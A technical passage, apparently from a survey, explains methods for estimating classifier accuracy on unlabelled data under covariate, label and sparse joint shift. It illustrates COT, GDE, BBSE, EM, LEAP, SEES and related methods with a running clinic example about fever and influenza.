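COT can also be wrong when nothing has changed. In the clinic's source data, the fever rule predicts influenza for 65% of patients, but only 50% have it. COT must assign the extra 15% to the other class, which counts each of them as an error of 0.692 instead of 0.308. It therefore estimates an accuracy of 69.2%, although the classifier is perfectly calibrated and 75% accurate. In the new batch, the predictions happen to match the quotas exactly, and COT gives 77.5%, the same as AC. Comparing COT's two estimates would suggest that accuracy rose by about 8 points, when it actually rose by 2.5 under covariate shift or fell by 9 under label shift.

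A variant called COTT applies a threshold to the costs, as ATC does to confidence. It sets the threshold so that the share of source examples with a cost above it matches the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs above the same threshold. This ties the estimate to the measured source accuracy if the costs vary enough.

Lu and colleagues calibrate the classifier with temperature scaling before applying COT, which they found works best with at least ten target images per class. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of images, but 2,000 images take only seconds, and a larger dataset can be split into batches. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is based mostly on heuristics and empirical observations.

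### Agreement between models

Another approach, generalised disagreement equality (GDE), trains a second classifier on the same data with a different random seed and uses the share of target inputs on which the two classifiers disagree as the estimated error.

Two training runs agree as often as one run is right if, for each input, the runs' predictions split across classes in the same proportions as the true labels. If h_k(x) is the share of many runs that predict class k for input x, and p(k|x) is the probability that the true label is k, then two random runs agree on x with probability Σ h_k(x)², and one random run is right with probability Σ h_k(x) p(k|x). For example, if 70% of runs predict influenza for a kind of patient and 70% of such patients have it, both probabilities are 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

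If only 40% of such patients have influenza in the target, the accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46%, but the runs still agree 58% of the time. So estimating accuracy from agreement also assumes that p(y|x) stays fixed. It further assumes that training produces models that differ enough, because two models that have both learned the fever rule agree about every patient, which gives an estimate of 100%.

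Lu and colleagues encountered this second problem in their experiments, where GDE consistently underestimated the error. They attribute this to both models starting from the same pretrained weights, so that only the order of the training data differed. Developers often start from pretrained weights, which limits where the method is useful.

### Scores that need a further step

Some predictors give a score instead of an accuracy. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, place the classifier's probabilities in a matrix P with one row for each of n target inputs and one column for each of k classes. Their score is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, divided by a constant that keeps it at or below 1:

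score = ‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) × n).

The singular values measure how much the rows of P extend in different directions. With ten classes and a large dataset, the score is 1 if every prediction is certain and the predictions are spread evenly over the classes. It falls to 0.32 if all predictions are certain but name the same class, and to 0.10 if every row gives each class the same probability. A high score requires both confidence and what the paper calls dispersity, the spread of predictions over the classes.

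For the clinic, the score rises from 0.76 on the source to 0.78 on the new batch. This rise correctly suggests higher accuracy under covariate shift but is misleading under label shift. The model's predictions are less varied on a target dominated by a few classes, even if it recognises each class as well as before. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one.

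MaNo also starts from the logits but has no term for variety. It first turns each row of logits into probabilities q, either with softmax or with a gentler function that replaces the exponential e^z by 1 + z + z²/2. It uses the gentler function when the softmax outputs are, on average, close to uniform. For two logits of 4 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.98 and the gentler function gives 0.93. The score is then

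MaNo = [(1/nk) Σ q⁴]^(1/4),

summed over all inputs and classes. The fourth power gives most of the weight to large probabilities. Swapping the classes within a row leaves the score unchanged, so a classifier that always answers "cat" with certainty gets the same score as one whose equally certain answers are evenly spread.

Neighbourhood invariance measures how stable a classifier's predictions are when its inputs are altered. It makes several altered copies of each target input, for example by cropping an image or replacing a few words, and records the largest share of copies that the classifier puts in the same class. If the classifier labels eight of ten copies of a photograph "dog", that photograph scores 0.8. The final score is the average over all target inputs. The method needs alterations that preserve the true label. Even then, a high score doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a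 classifier that gives every input the same label gets a perfect score.

To convert such a score into an accuracy, a user must measure both on several labelled datasets. Deng and colleagues use artificially corrupted versions of the source data, whose labels they know, to fit a line that predicts accuracy on real datasets from the score. This assumes that the relationship between score and accuracy is the same for real shifts as for artificial ones.

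| Method | What it needs besides the classifier and target inputs | When its result is right |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Labelled source data, if the model needs calibrating | Average confidence equals accuracy on the target |
| DoC | Labelled source data | Confidence exceeds accuracy by the same amount in source and target |
| ATC | Labelled source data | Correct predictions below the threshold balance wrong ones above it on the target |
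| COT | Source class frequencies and a calibrated model | Class frequencies are fixed, and the cheapest assignment costs as much as the true error |
| COTT | Labelled source data | Class frequencies are fixed, and the share of high costs still matches the error |
| GDE | A second, independently trained model | The models disagree as often as one of them is wrong |
| Nuclear norm, MaNo | Labelled datasets, if an accuracy figure is wanted | Higher scores go with higher accuracy |
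| Neighbourhood invariance | Alterations that preserve the label, and labelled datasets for an accuracy figure | More stable predictions are more often right |

### Three meanings of "covariate shift"

Papers on these methods use the same term for different conditions. Garg and colleagues use it to mean that p(y|x) is fixed. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use it the same way in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, and state that AC and ATC require this condition.

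Lu and colleagues say they estimate performance under covariate shift, such as changes in an object's appearance or camera degradation. The condition they state is that the target's label distribution doesn't change. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* describes covariate shift as a setting in which the source and target share the same set of classes. Deng and colleagues also assume shared classes, but call this the closed-set setting.

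The clinic's two possible targets show how much these conditions differ:

| Condition called "covariate shift" | Target with 77.5% accuracy | Target with 66% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) is fixed | Yes | No |
| Class frequencies are fixed | No, influenza falls from 50% to 41.8% | No, influenza falls from 50% to 20% |
| The set of classes is the same | Yes | Yes |

Fixed class frequencies do not determine a classifier's accuracy. Suppose half of the new patients have a fever and half have influenza. These could be the same patients or two separate groups, so a rule that predicts influenza whenever a patient has a fever could be right for everyone or for no one. COT gets a single estimate by choosing the assignment of labels to patients that best fits the classifier's probabilities.

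Requiring only that the set of classes stay the same rules out even less. It excludes a new disease at the clinic, but allows any change in how common influenza is or in how it relates to fever. If a method is described as being for covariate shift, the user therefore has to check which condition the term refers to in that paper.

### Adding a second source of knowledge

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* proposes FRAP, a method that supplements the classifier with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. The paper uses CLIP and SigLIP, which measure how well an image matches a text such as a class name. These models may recognise kinds of image that were missing from the classifier's training data.

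FRAP first converts the foundation model's similarity scores into probabilities. Left as they are, these scores give nearly the same probability to every class, so FRAP chooses a temperature that brings them as close as possible to the classifier's outputs on the target images. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each image, weighting each model by its confidence. The image's score is

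s(x) = Σ p_k(x) q_k(x),

where p_k(x) is the classifier's probability for class k and q_k(x) is the combined probability. Finally, FRAP sets a threshold on labelled source data in the same way as ATC and reports the share of target images below it as the estimated error.

For example, if the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the foundation model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.63. If the foundation model instead gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the two models disagree on the more likely class and the score falls to 0.58. Such disagreement makes an image more likely to fall below the threshold.

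The paper derives the score by replacing accuracy with the average probability that the classifier gives to the true class. For the clinic's source data, that average is 64%, whereas the accuracy is 75%. The threshold compensates for such gaps, and removing it raised FRAP's average error in the paper's tests from 6.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

The tests covered 18 groups of image datasets. With CLIP, FRAP had the lowest average error, but COTT's was only slightly higher, at 6.7 points, and FRAP was the best method on only six groups. FRAP's results depend partly on what CLIP has learned. On satellite images, treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an error of 41 points, which FRAP reduced to 3.4.

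The paper also replaced the foundation model with random probabilities. The average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's 8.5. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore seems to come from the classifier's own outputs and the threshold, with CLIP removing a further 1.6 points of error. Fitting the temperature to the target made little difference for CLIP. For SigLIP, it gave an error of 7.3 points, compared with 5.7 using the model's own fixed setting.

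Unlike reweighting, a foundation model can supply information about p(y|x) for images with no source counterpart. But its output also depends only on the input, so a reference model whose only input is whether a patient has a fever could not distinguish the clinic's 77.5% target from its 66% one.

### Radar detectors and changing predicted labels

Zang and colleagues study a case where fixed class frequencies are more plausible. Their classifiers detect objects at sea from radar echoes. Waves also reflect the signal, and these unwanted echoes, called clutter, change with the weather. Zang and colleagues assume that the class frequencies stay roughly the same when the clutter changes.

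It proposes two estimators, POT and TPOT. POT uses the same formula as COT, and TPOT thresholds the assignment costs as COTT does, so the experiments effectively test COT and COTT on radar data.

The data come from a radar in Yantai, China, that observed two steel buoys and passing cargo ships over three days in November 2022. The researchers added a simulated object as another class. They trained eight detectors, each on one of 71 recordings, and estimated each detector's error on the other 70. To stop the many easy recordings from dominating the results, they averaged the estimation errors within bands of true error rate and gave each band equal weight.

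| Balanced average error, in percentage points | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| DoC | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC, using confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| POT | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| TPOT | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Zang and colleagues also plotted estimation error against pseudo-label shift, the gap between the detector's predicted class proportions and the true ones. AC's error grew with this gap, while POT's showed no comparable growth and mostly stayed below 10 points. Detectors that had become unreliable often still assigned high confidence to their predictions, so AC and ATC missed the worst failures.

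The paper explains AC's errors by proving that its estimated error is the lowest obtainable with any set of class quotas. AC's estimate is therefore no higher than POT's, but it can still exceed the true error if the model is underconfident. A second, more conclusive result is that the true error is never smaller than the pseudo-label shift, because every excess prediction of a class is a mistake. AC therefore underestimates the true error whenever its estimate is below that shift.

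However, calculating the pseudo-label shift without labels requires assuming the true class proportions. A detector may report more ships because rough water looks like ships or because more ships have arrived. In both cases, POT compares the reported proportions with the old ones and counts the excess as error. None of the paper's experiments deliberately changes the class proportions, so they do not show how large POT's error would be when more ships have actually arrived.

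## Predicting accuracy when class frequencies change

Confidence optimal transport and the radar estimators assume that class frequencies stay the same. Under label shift, also called prior probability shift, these frequencies change. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the new frequencies, which can then be used to calculate the model's accuracy.

### Fixed recognition rates

A trained classifier's prediction ŷ depends only on the input x. Label shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged, so p(ŷ|y) does not change either, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) show in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The classifier therefore recognises the same share of each class as before. If r_y is that share for class y, measured on labelled source data, then

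target accuracy = Σ p_t(y) r_y.

The clinic's fever rule correctly classifies 90% of patients with influenza and 60% of those without it. If q is the new share of patients with influenza, the rule's accuracy is 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q), or 0.6 + 0.3q, where q is the only unknown.

Even without an estimate of q, the accuracy must be between 60% and 90%. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) state in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that, in general, accuracy under label shift cannot fall below the recognition rate of the worst-recognised class, which is 60% here. If that rate is good enough for the intended use, nobody needs to estimate the new class frequencies.

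### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The true share is probably not 5%, because the model misses some cases and raises some false alarms. Their method, black-box shift estimation (BBSE), corrects for both kinds of mistake:

1. On labelled source data that the classifier was not trained on, record the share of examples that belong to class j and get prediction i, for every pair of classes. These shares form the confusion matrix C.
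2. Record the share of target inputs that get each prediction. These shares form the vector μ.
3. Solve the linear equations Cw = μ, where wⱼ is the weight p_t(j)/p_s(j).
4. Multiply each weight by the class's source frequency to get its target frequency.

The equations hold because p(ŷ|y) stays fixed when class frequencies change. If a class becomes twice as common, each of its cells in the confusion matrix doubles, and the cells for prediction i must still add up to the observed share of examples predicted as class i.

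In the clinic's source data, 45% of patients have influenza and a fever, 20% have only a fever, 5% have only influenza and 30% have neither. Half of the new patients have a fever, so the equations are

0.45w₁ + 0.20w₀ = 0.5 and 0.05w₁ + 0.30w₀ = 0.5.

The solution is w₁ = 0.4 for influenza and w₀ = 1.6 for the rest. Since half of the source patients had influenza, q = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With two classes, the method reduces to the earlier equation 0.5 = 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q), which gives the same q and an accuracy of 66%. In general,

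q = (share predicted positive − f)/(t − f),

where t is the share of positive examples that the classifier predicts to be positive, and f is the share of negative ones. Researchers who study the estimation of class frequencies, a task they call quantification, know this formula as adjusted classify and count. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar correction in the 1960s.

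BBSE works with classifiers that are inaccurate, biased or uncalibrated, because the confusion matrix records their mistakes. The estimate of q can also come from a different classifier than the one whose accuracy is being predicted. For example, q cannot be estimated from the classifier that never reports influenza, but that classifier's accuracy can be calculated using the fever rule's estimate of q.

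Reducing each input to a predicted class also makes BBSE practical for images. Lipton and colleagues compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which estimates the weights by comparing the inputs themselves. On handwritten digits with simulated label shift, BBSE's error fell faster as the dataset grew, and kernel mean matching could not handle more than about 8,000 examples.

### When the classifier is barely informative

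The formula for q fails if t = f, because the predictions are then unrelated to the labels. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) shows that, under label shift, any classifier whose predictions depend on the label recovers the true frequencies if the shares are known exactly. But a finite sample gives only estimates of the shares, and when t is close to f, small errors in those estimates cause large errors in q.

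Suppose a different classifier flags 55% of influenza patients and 50% of the others. If 20% of the new patients have influenza, it should flag 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 51% of them. In a sample of 1,000 patients, this share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the sample share is 52.5%, which is 1.5 points too high, the estimate is q = (0.525 − 0.50)/0.05 = 50% instead of 20%. With the fever rule, the same error would give q = (0.515 − 0.40)/0.5 = 23%.

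The recognition rates are also estimates. With 1,000 labelled patients, half of them with influenza, the 5-point difference between t and f has a standard error of about 3 points. Sampling error could easily halve or double the difference, which would change the estimate of q.

An estimate of accuracy can be good even when the estimate of q is poor. The weak classifier is right for 55% of influenza patients and 50% of the others, so its accuracy must be between 50% and 55%, whatever q is. A classifier that flags 90% of influenza patients and 85% of the others also has a t − f of 0.05, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 90%. An error of 20 points in q would change its estimated accuracy by 15 points.

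Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the weights for any number of classes. With n labelled source examples, m target inputs and k classes, the squared error is, with high probability, at most

(C₀/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where C₀ is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. This value is zero if the classifier cannot distinguish some of the classes, and for a perfect classifier it equals the frequency of the rarest class. At the clinic, it would be 0.5 for a perfect classifier, 0.24 for the fever rule and 0.025 for the weak classifier. The bound is therefore about 90 times as large for the weak classifier as for the fever rule. Because σ depends only on source data, a developer can calculate it before any target data arrive, and Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier for which it is largest.

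If a classifier never predicts a rare class, the equations have no unique solution. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted probabilities instead of the predicted classes, merging the classes that cannot be separated, or using a pseudo-inverse, which selects one solution by a fixed rule. Sampling error can also make the weight of a rare class negative, and they set negative weights to zero.

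### The likelihood route

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the frequencies from the classifier's probabilities. They look for the class frequencies that make the observed target inputs most likely, using an algorithm called expectation maximisation (EM):

1. Start with the source frequencies as the estimate q(y).
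2. For each target input, multiply the classifier's probability for each class by q(y)/p_s(y), then rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
3. Average these new probabilities over all target inputs to get a new q(y).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

With ideal probabilities, the clinic's classifier gives influenza a probability of 0.692 for patients with a fever and 0.143 for the rest. The first average over the new batch is 41.8%, which is the influenza share under covariate shift. The estimate falls to 36.2% and 32.4% in the next two rounds and settles at 20%, which is also BBSE's estimate.

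EM assumes the classifier's probabilities are correct for the source, so it can fail if they are not. Suppose the classifier still predicts influenza for exactly the patients with a fever, but reports probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average over the new batch is 50%, the same as in the source, so EM stops immediately and the predicted accuracy is 75% instead of 66%. BBSE would still give 66% because it uses only the predicted classes.

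Temperature scaling does not help here. It might change the two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, but they would still sum to 1, and their average over the batch would still be 50%. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant to each class's logit, which is enough to recover 0.692 and 0.143. A related method, vector scaling, gives each class its own multiplier and constant.

Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method on artificial data with two classes. They trained a neural network on 500 examples of each class and tested it on samples of 1,000, averaging over ten runs. When the true share of the first class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. When it was 90%, EM estimated 85.6% and the confusion-matrix method 80.9%.

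This comparison probably understates what the confusion-matrix method can do. The network's reported accuracies imply that counting its predictions would have given about 18% and 80%, so the confusion matrix made almost no correction. Saerens and colleagues estimated the matrix on the training set, where a network typically makes fewer mistakes than on new data.

### LEIP: updating the frequencies one input at a time

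Zhang and colleagues propose LEIP, which counts predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities. It first accepts the classifier's most confident predictions on the target data and counts how many fall in each class. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, adjusting each one's probabilities to the current class counts, as in step 2 of EM, and adding one to the count of the most probable class. Finally, it uses the completed counts to adjust the probabilities for every input, classifies all the inputs again, and reports the resulting class frequencies.

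Suppose cats and dogs were equally common in the source, and LEIP has so far counted 80 dogs and 20 cats. The next image has a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. The adjustment multiplies these by 0.4 and 1.6, which gives 0.24 and 0.64, so LEIP counts the image as a dog.

The share of predictions accepted at the start equals the lowest recognition rate of any class. Zhang and colleagues argue that almost all of these predictions should be correct if the classifier is accurate and gives most inputs a high confidence. The clinic's fever rule does not meet this condition. LEIP would start with the patients without a fever, count them all as free of influenza, and then count everyone else the same way, so its estimate of q would be 0%. The confidence for patients with a fever equals the threshold, and if LEIP also accepted them at the start, its estimate would be 50%. The true share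 under label shift is 20%, which both EM and BBSE estimate correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested LEIP on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). For each strength of shift, they drew 50 sets of random class frequencies and sampled test images to match. They compared LEIP with EM and with RLLS, a version of BBSE that uses regularisation to stabilise the weights. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the strongest shift, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration and for estimating the confusion matrix.

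| Mean squared error of the class weights, × 1,000 | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

RLLS did best when the classifier was uncalibrated or was calibrated only with temperature scaling, and LEIP did best with either of the other two calibration methods. The choice of calibration mattered more than the choice between EM and LEIP. On MNIST, EM did slightly better than LEIP in several of the tests with no calibration or only temperature scaling.

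EM's results also depended on how Zhang and colleagues calculated the source frequencies. The table uses averages of the classifier's probabilities on the labelled images. When the researchers counted the labels instead, EM's error with temperature scaling fell from 9.53 to 2.47 and LEIP's from 7.57 to 1.97. These experiments measure errors in the class weights, so they do not directly show how well LEIP would predict accuracy.

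### Filling in the whole table with LEAP

Users often care about a measure other than accuracy. A clinic, for example, may care more about precision, the share of its influenza predictions that are right. In *LEAP*, Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) develop a family of methods that they first proposed in *A Simple Method for Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Prior Probability Shift*. Linear Equations for Accuracy Prediction (LEAP) estimates the share of target examples in every combination of true and predicted class. With n classes, there are n² combinations, so LEAP needs n² independent linear equations.

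For the clinic, let a be the share of new patients with influenza and a fever, b the share with only influenza, c the share with only a fever and d the share with neither. The four equations could be

- a + b + c + d = 1, because the cells cover all patients
- a + c = 0.5, the observed share with a fever
- a = 0.9(a + b), because 90% of influenza patients still have a fever
- c = 0.4(c + d), because 40% of the others still do.

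The solution is a = 0.18, b = 0.02, c = 0.32 and d = 0.48. Accuracy is a + d = 66%, as before. Precision is a/(a + c) = 36%, down from 69% in the source, and F1 falls from 0.78 to 0.51. The 9-point drop in accuracy understates how much less useful the fever rule has become for finding influenza.

An estimate of q from another method provides further equations, such as a + b = q. There are then more equations than unknowns, and the members of the LEAP family differ in which equations they use. The extra equations let LEAP benefit from better estimators of class frequencies, such as KDEy, which models how the classifier's probabilities are distributed within each class and finds the mix of classes that best matches the target. LEAP gives a single figure for each measure. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani propose three methods that also report how uncertain their estimates are in a later paper, *Uncertainty-aware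 classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift* (2026).

### Choosing a model for each batch

Developers normally choose among models by comparing their accuracy on labelled source data. Under label shift, the best model can change with the class frequencies, as it did at the clinic. In *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*, Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) therefore use LEAP to choose a model for each batch of unlabelled data. They train many models once and store them. When a batch arrives, they predict every model's accuracy on it and use the model with the highest predicted accuracy. The selection is "transductive" because it applies only to that batch.

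They tested this on tabular datasets from a public repository, using four types of classifier with many settings, including different class weights, which produce models suited to different class frequencies. For each dataset, they held out 30% of the data and drew 1,000 batches of 100 examples from it, each with randomly chosen class frequencies. They split the remaining data equally between training the models and estimating their accuracy.

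Across the 29 datasets the paper reports, average accuracy was 77.1% for models chosen using LEAP and 74.5% for models chosen by source accuracy. A neural network with default settings averaged 74.3%, so choosing by source accuracy brought almost no benefit. The methods performed similarly when class frequencies changed little, and LEAP's advantage grew with the size of the shift. For large shifts, using LEAP was nearly as good as always choosing the best model.

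The change in accuracy varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.9% on a dataset of credit applicants in Germany, but fell from 42.3% to 34.9% on one about wine quality. The researchers created each batch by random sampling within classes, which ensured that LEAP's assumption of label shift held. Real batches may not satisfy that assumption.

### Changes within a class

All these methods fail if the inputs within a class change. Suppose influenza is as common as before, but a new strain causes a fever in only 60% of patients instead of 90%. Half of the clinic's new patients then have a fever, as in the original example. BBSE again estimates that 20% have influenza and that the fever rule is right for 66%, when in fact 50% have influenza and the rule is right for 60%.

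In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), González, Moreo and Sebastiani measured how dataset shift affects estimates of class frequencies. They trained classifiers on 5,000 Amazon reviews to separate positive from negative, and tested on samples of 500. In one experiment, they changed only the share of positive reviews. In another, they trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books, with half of the reviews positive in both sets.

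| Average error in the estimated share of positive reviews, in percentage points | Share changes by about 50 points | Electronics to books, share unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions | 17 | 10.7 |
| Adjusted classify and count | 9 | 14.7 |
| EM | 2–3 | 20.0 |

EM was the best of the three under label shift and the worst when the product category changed. The change in wording altered the corrected estimates as if the share of positive reviews had changed, which made them worse than the uncorrected count. LEAP also assumes label shift, and *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) found it no better than a naive baseline under covariate shift.

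Adjusted classify and count also made some very large errors under pure label shift, mostly when only 2% of the training reviews were positive or only 2% were negative. González and colleagues found that t − f was below 0.05 in 46 of its 100 worst results, so the classifiers in those 46 cases were less informative than the clinic's classifier with t = 55% and f = 50%.

The appearance of a class can also change when the proportions of its subclasses change. Ecologists who count plankton from photographs often group many species into one class, and González and colleagues point out that such a class may grow because only one of its species has become more common. The average appearance of the class then changes, which violates the label shift assumption. If the source labels record the species, treating each species as a class restores the assumption, but the classifier must then be able to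 tell the species apart.

### Classes absent from the source

BBSE requires every class in the target to occur in the source. A source class can be absent from the target, because it then gets a weight of zero.

Suppose that 10% of the clinic's new patients have influenza, 20% have a new disease that always causes a fever, and 70% have neither. Then 9% + 20% + 28% = 57% of them have a fever. BBSE attributes the extra fevers to influenza and estimates q = (0.57 − 0.40)/0.5 = 34%, so it predicts an accuracy of 70%. But the fever rule classifies every patient with the new disease as having influenza, so it is right for only 9% + 42% = 51% of the batch.

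A class that is very rare in the source data causes a milder version of this problem. If it becomes common in the target data, its weight is very large, and the error bound grows with the size of the weights. Developers who can choose which examples to label, but do not know the future class frequencies, should therefore collect equal numbers from each class, as Lipton and colleagues recommend.

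## When a few features change, alone or together with the labels

Many real changes are neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift. For example, a clinic may see more older patients in a winter when influenza has also become more common among them. Two further assumptions allow only a few features to change, and one of them also allows the labels to change.

### Covariate shift in a few features

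Let x_I be the features whose distribution changes and x_R the remaining ones. Sparse covariate shift means that everything else stays fixed once x_I is known:

p_t(x_R, y|x_I) = p_s(x_R, y|x_I).

The definition comes from Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who are not the team behind Mandoline. Their example is two censuses between which many people move from one city to another and nothing else changes.

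The importance weight then depends only on the shifted features, because the other factors cancel:

p_t(x)/p_s(x) = p_t(x_I)/p_s(x_I).

Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so weighting on all ten requires estimating 1,024 weights. If only one feature has changed, only two weights are needed. If 1,000 labelled examples were drawn at random, with every combination equally likely, about 38% of the combinations would have no examples, but each value of a single feature would have about 500.

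Weighting on fewer features also tends to make the estimate more precise. Suppose one feature goes from 50% "yes" in the source to 70% in the target. The "yes" examples get a weight of 1.4 and the others 0.6, so 1,000 labelled examples have an effective sample size of 862. If all ten features changed independently by this much, the effective sample size would be 227, even with perfectly known weights. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) found the same problem in training. Models trained with the true weights often did badly when there were many features, and selecting features first tended to raise the effective sample size and improve the models.

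Ignoring a feature is safe only if it has not changed or does not affect the model's accuracy. Otherwise the estimate is biased in the same way as Mandoline's when the user leaves out a slice.

### Letting the labels change too

Sparse joint shift lets the labels change together with a few features. The remaining features keep their distribution once both are known:

p_t(x_R|x_I, y) = p_s(x_R|x_I, y).

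The weight is now p_t(x_I, y)/p_s(x_I, y), so it depends on the shifted features and the label. Chen and colleagues write m for the largest number of features that may shift.

In the paper's main example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers are leaving in some states and fewer in others, but within each state, those who leave resemble those who left before, and those who stay resemble those who stayed before. This is label shift within each state. In general, sparse joint shift is label shift within every group defined by the shifted features, and the sizes of the groups may also change.

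If no feature shifts, there is only one group, and the assumption reduces to ordinary label shift. Sparse covariate shift is also a special case, because if p(x_R, y|x_I) stays fixed, so does p(x_R|x_I, y), and the weight is the same for every label.

| Assumption | What the weight depends on | Weights for ten yes-or-no features and two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | All features | 1,024 |
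| Sparse covariate shift, one feature | The shifted feature | 2 |
| Label shift | The label | 2 |
| Sparse joint shift, one feature | The shifted feature and the label | 4 |
| No assumption | All features and the label | 2,048 |

Sparse joint shift also includes cases that are neither label shift nor covariate shift. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the probability of class 1 for the same pair of feature values rises from 1/22 in the source to 1/3 in the target. So p(y|x) can change, but only in a way that depends on the shifted features.

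### When the inputs leave only one explanation

The four weights in the table involve target labels, which are unavailable. Whether the inputs alone can determine the weights depends on the features that did not shift.

Suppose the clinic also records coughs. In the source, 80% of patients with influenza have a cough and 30% of the others do, and coughs and fevers are unrelated within each class. In a new batch, 30% of patients have both symptoms, 20% have only a fever, 25% have only a cough and 25% have neither. Two explanations fit these figures exactly:

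- Half of the patients still have influenza, but a new strain causes a fever in only 60% of them instead of 90%. The fever rule is right for 60% of the batch.
- Only 20% of patients have influenza, and coughs have become more common among the others, at 48.75% instead of 30%. The fever rule is right for 66%.

Both explanations are sparse joint shifts with one shifted feature, so assuming sparse joint shift is not enough to tell which accuracy is correct. Data on a third symptom could distinguish them. Suppose muscle aches affect 70% of patients with influenza and 20% of patients without it, regardless of their other symptoms. Then 45% of the new patients would have aches under the first explanation and 30% under the second.

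Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. The target inputs are consistent with only one joint distribution of features and labels if a condition holds for every rival set of up to m features. When the values of the rival features and the features that really shifted are fixed, the source distributions of the remaining features in the different classes must be linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'.

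With two classes, the remaining features must still carry information about the label. With three or more, they must do more than distinguish every pair of classes. If class C looks like an even mixture of A and B, extra cases of C look the same as extra cases of A and B in equal numbers.

With only fever and cough, the two rival sets together include every feature, so none is left to distinguish between them. This can happen whenever m is at least half the number of features, so the guarantee requires the shift to be sparse. It also assumes sparse joint shift, and if that assumption is false, a unique answer can still be wrong.

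### How SEES finds the weights

Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, looks for weights w(x, y) that depend on the label and at most m features. The reweighted source inputs should match the target inputs when the labels are ignored:

Σ_y w(x, y) p_s(x, y) ≈ p_t(x).

SEES then estimates the change in accuracy by averaging (w − 1)c over the labelled source examples, where w is the example's weight and c is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. To explain the shift, it also reports which features the weights depend on.

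There are two versions. SEES-d is for discrete features, and continuous ones have to be divided into ranges first:

1. Choose m, and list every set J of m features.
2. For each J, assign an unknown weight to every combination of J's values and a label.
3. Take every group of 2m features that contains J. For each group, count how often each combination of feature values and predicted class occurs in the target. Count the same combinations in the source, separately for each true label.
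4. Find the weights that bring the source counts closest to the target counts, measured by the sum of squared differences.
5. Keep the set J with the smallest total difference, together with its weights.

The groups have 2m features so that at least one group contains both J and the set that really shifted. Including the predicted class helps because a good classifier's prediction summarizes the information about the label in all the other features. For a fixed J, step 4 is a linear regression, but the number of possible sets grows quickly with m. With 23 features, there are 23 sets for m = 1 and 1,771 for m = 3.

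Chen and colleagues prove that SEES-d finds the right features with high probability if exactly m features shift, the classes satisfy a linear-independence condition and the samples are large enough. They also state that the error of the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Their proof gives this rate only for the squared error, so 100 times as much data makes the bound on the error about 3 times smaller, not the 10 times that the stated rate implies.

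SEES-c is for continuous features and extends KLIEP to weights that also depend on the label. As the target labels are missing, SEES-c averages each input's weight over the possible labels, using a source-trained model's estimate of p_s(y|x). It maximises the target average of

log Σ_y p_s(y|x) w(x, y).

The user builds w from simple functions of the features, each with a non-negative coefficient for every label. The weights must average 1 over the source. A penalty on the combined size of each feature's coefficients pushes the coefficients of unneeded features towards zero, and SEES-c reports the m features whose coefficients are largest. (The published formula adds this penalty to a quantity being maximised, which would reward large coefficients. It should be subtracted.)

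In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used the value of each continuous feature as its function. Since the coefficients cannot be negative, the resulting weight can increase with age but cannot decrease. To represent a younger target population, a user would have to add a function that decreases with age.

### The COVID-19 case

Chen and colleagues illustrate SEES with Israeli government data on COVID-19 tests from January 2022. A model uses demographic details and symptoms to predict whether a person tests positive. They sampled a source dataset and a target dataset, each with 5,000 younger and 5,000 older people, and changed only how many were positive, to imitate a variant that is more harmful to older people.

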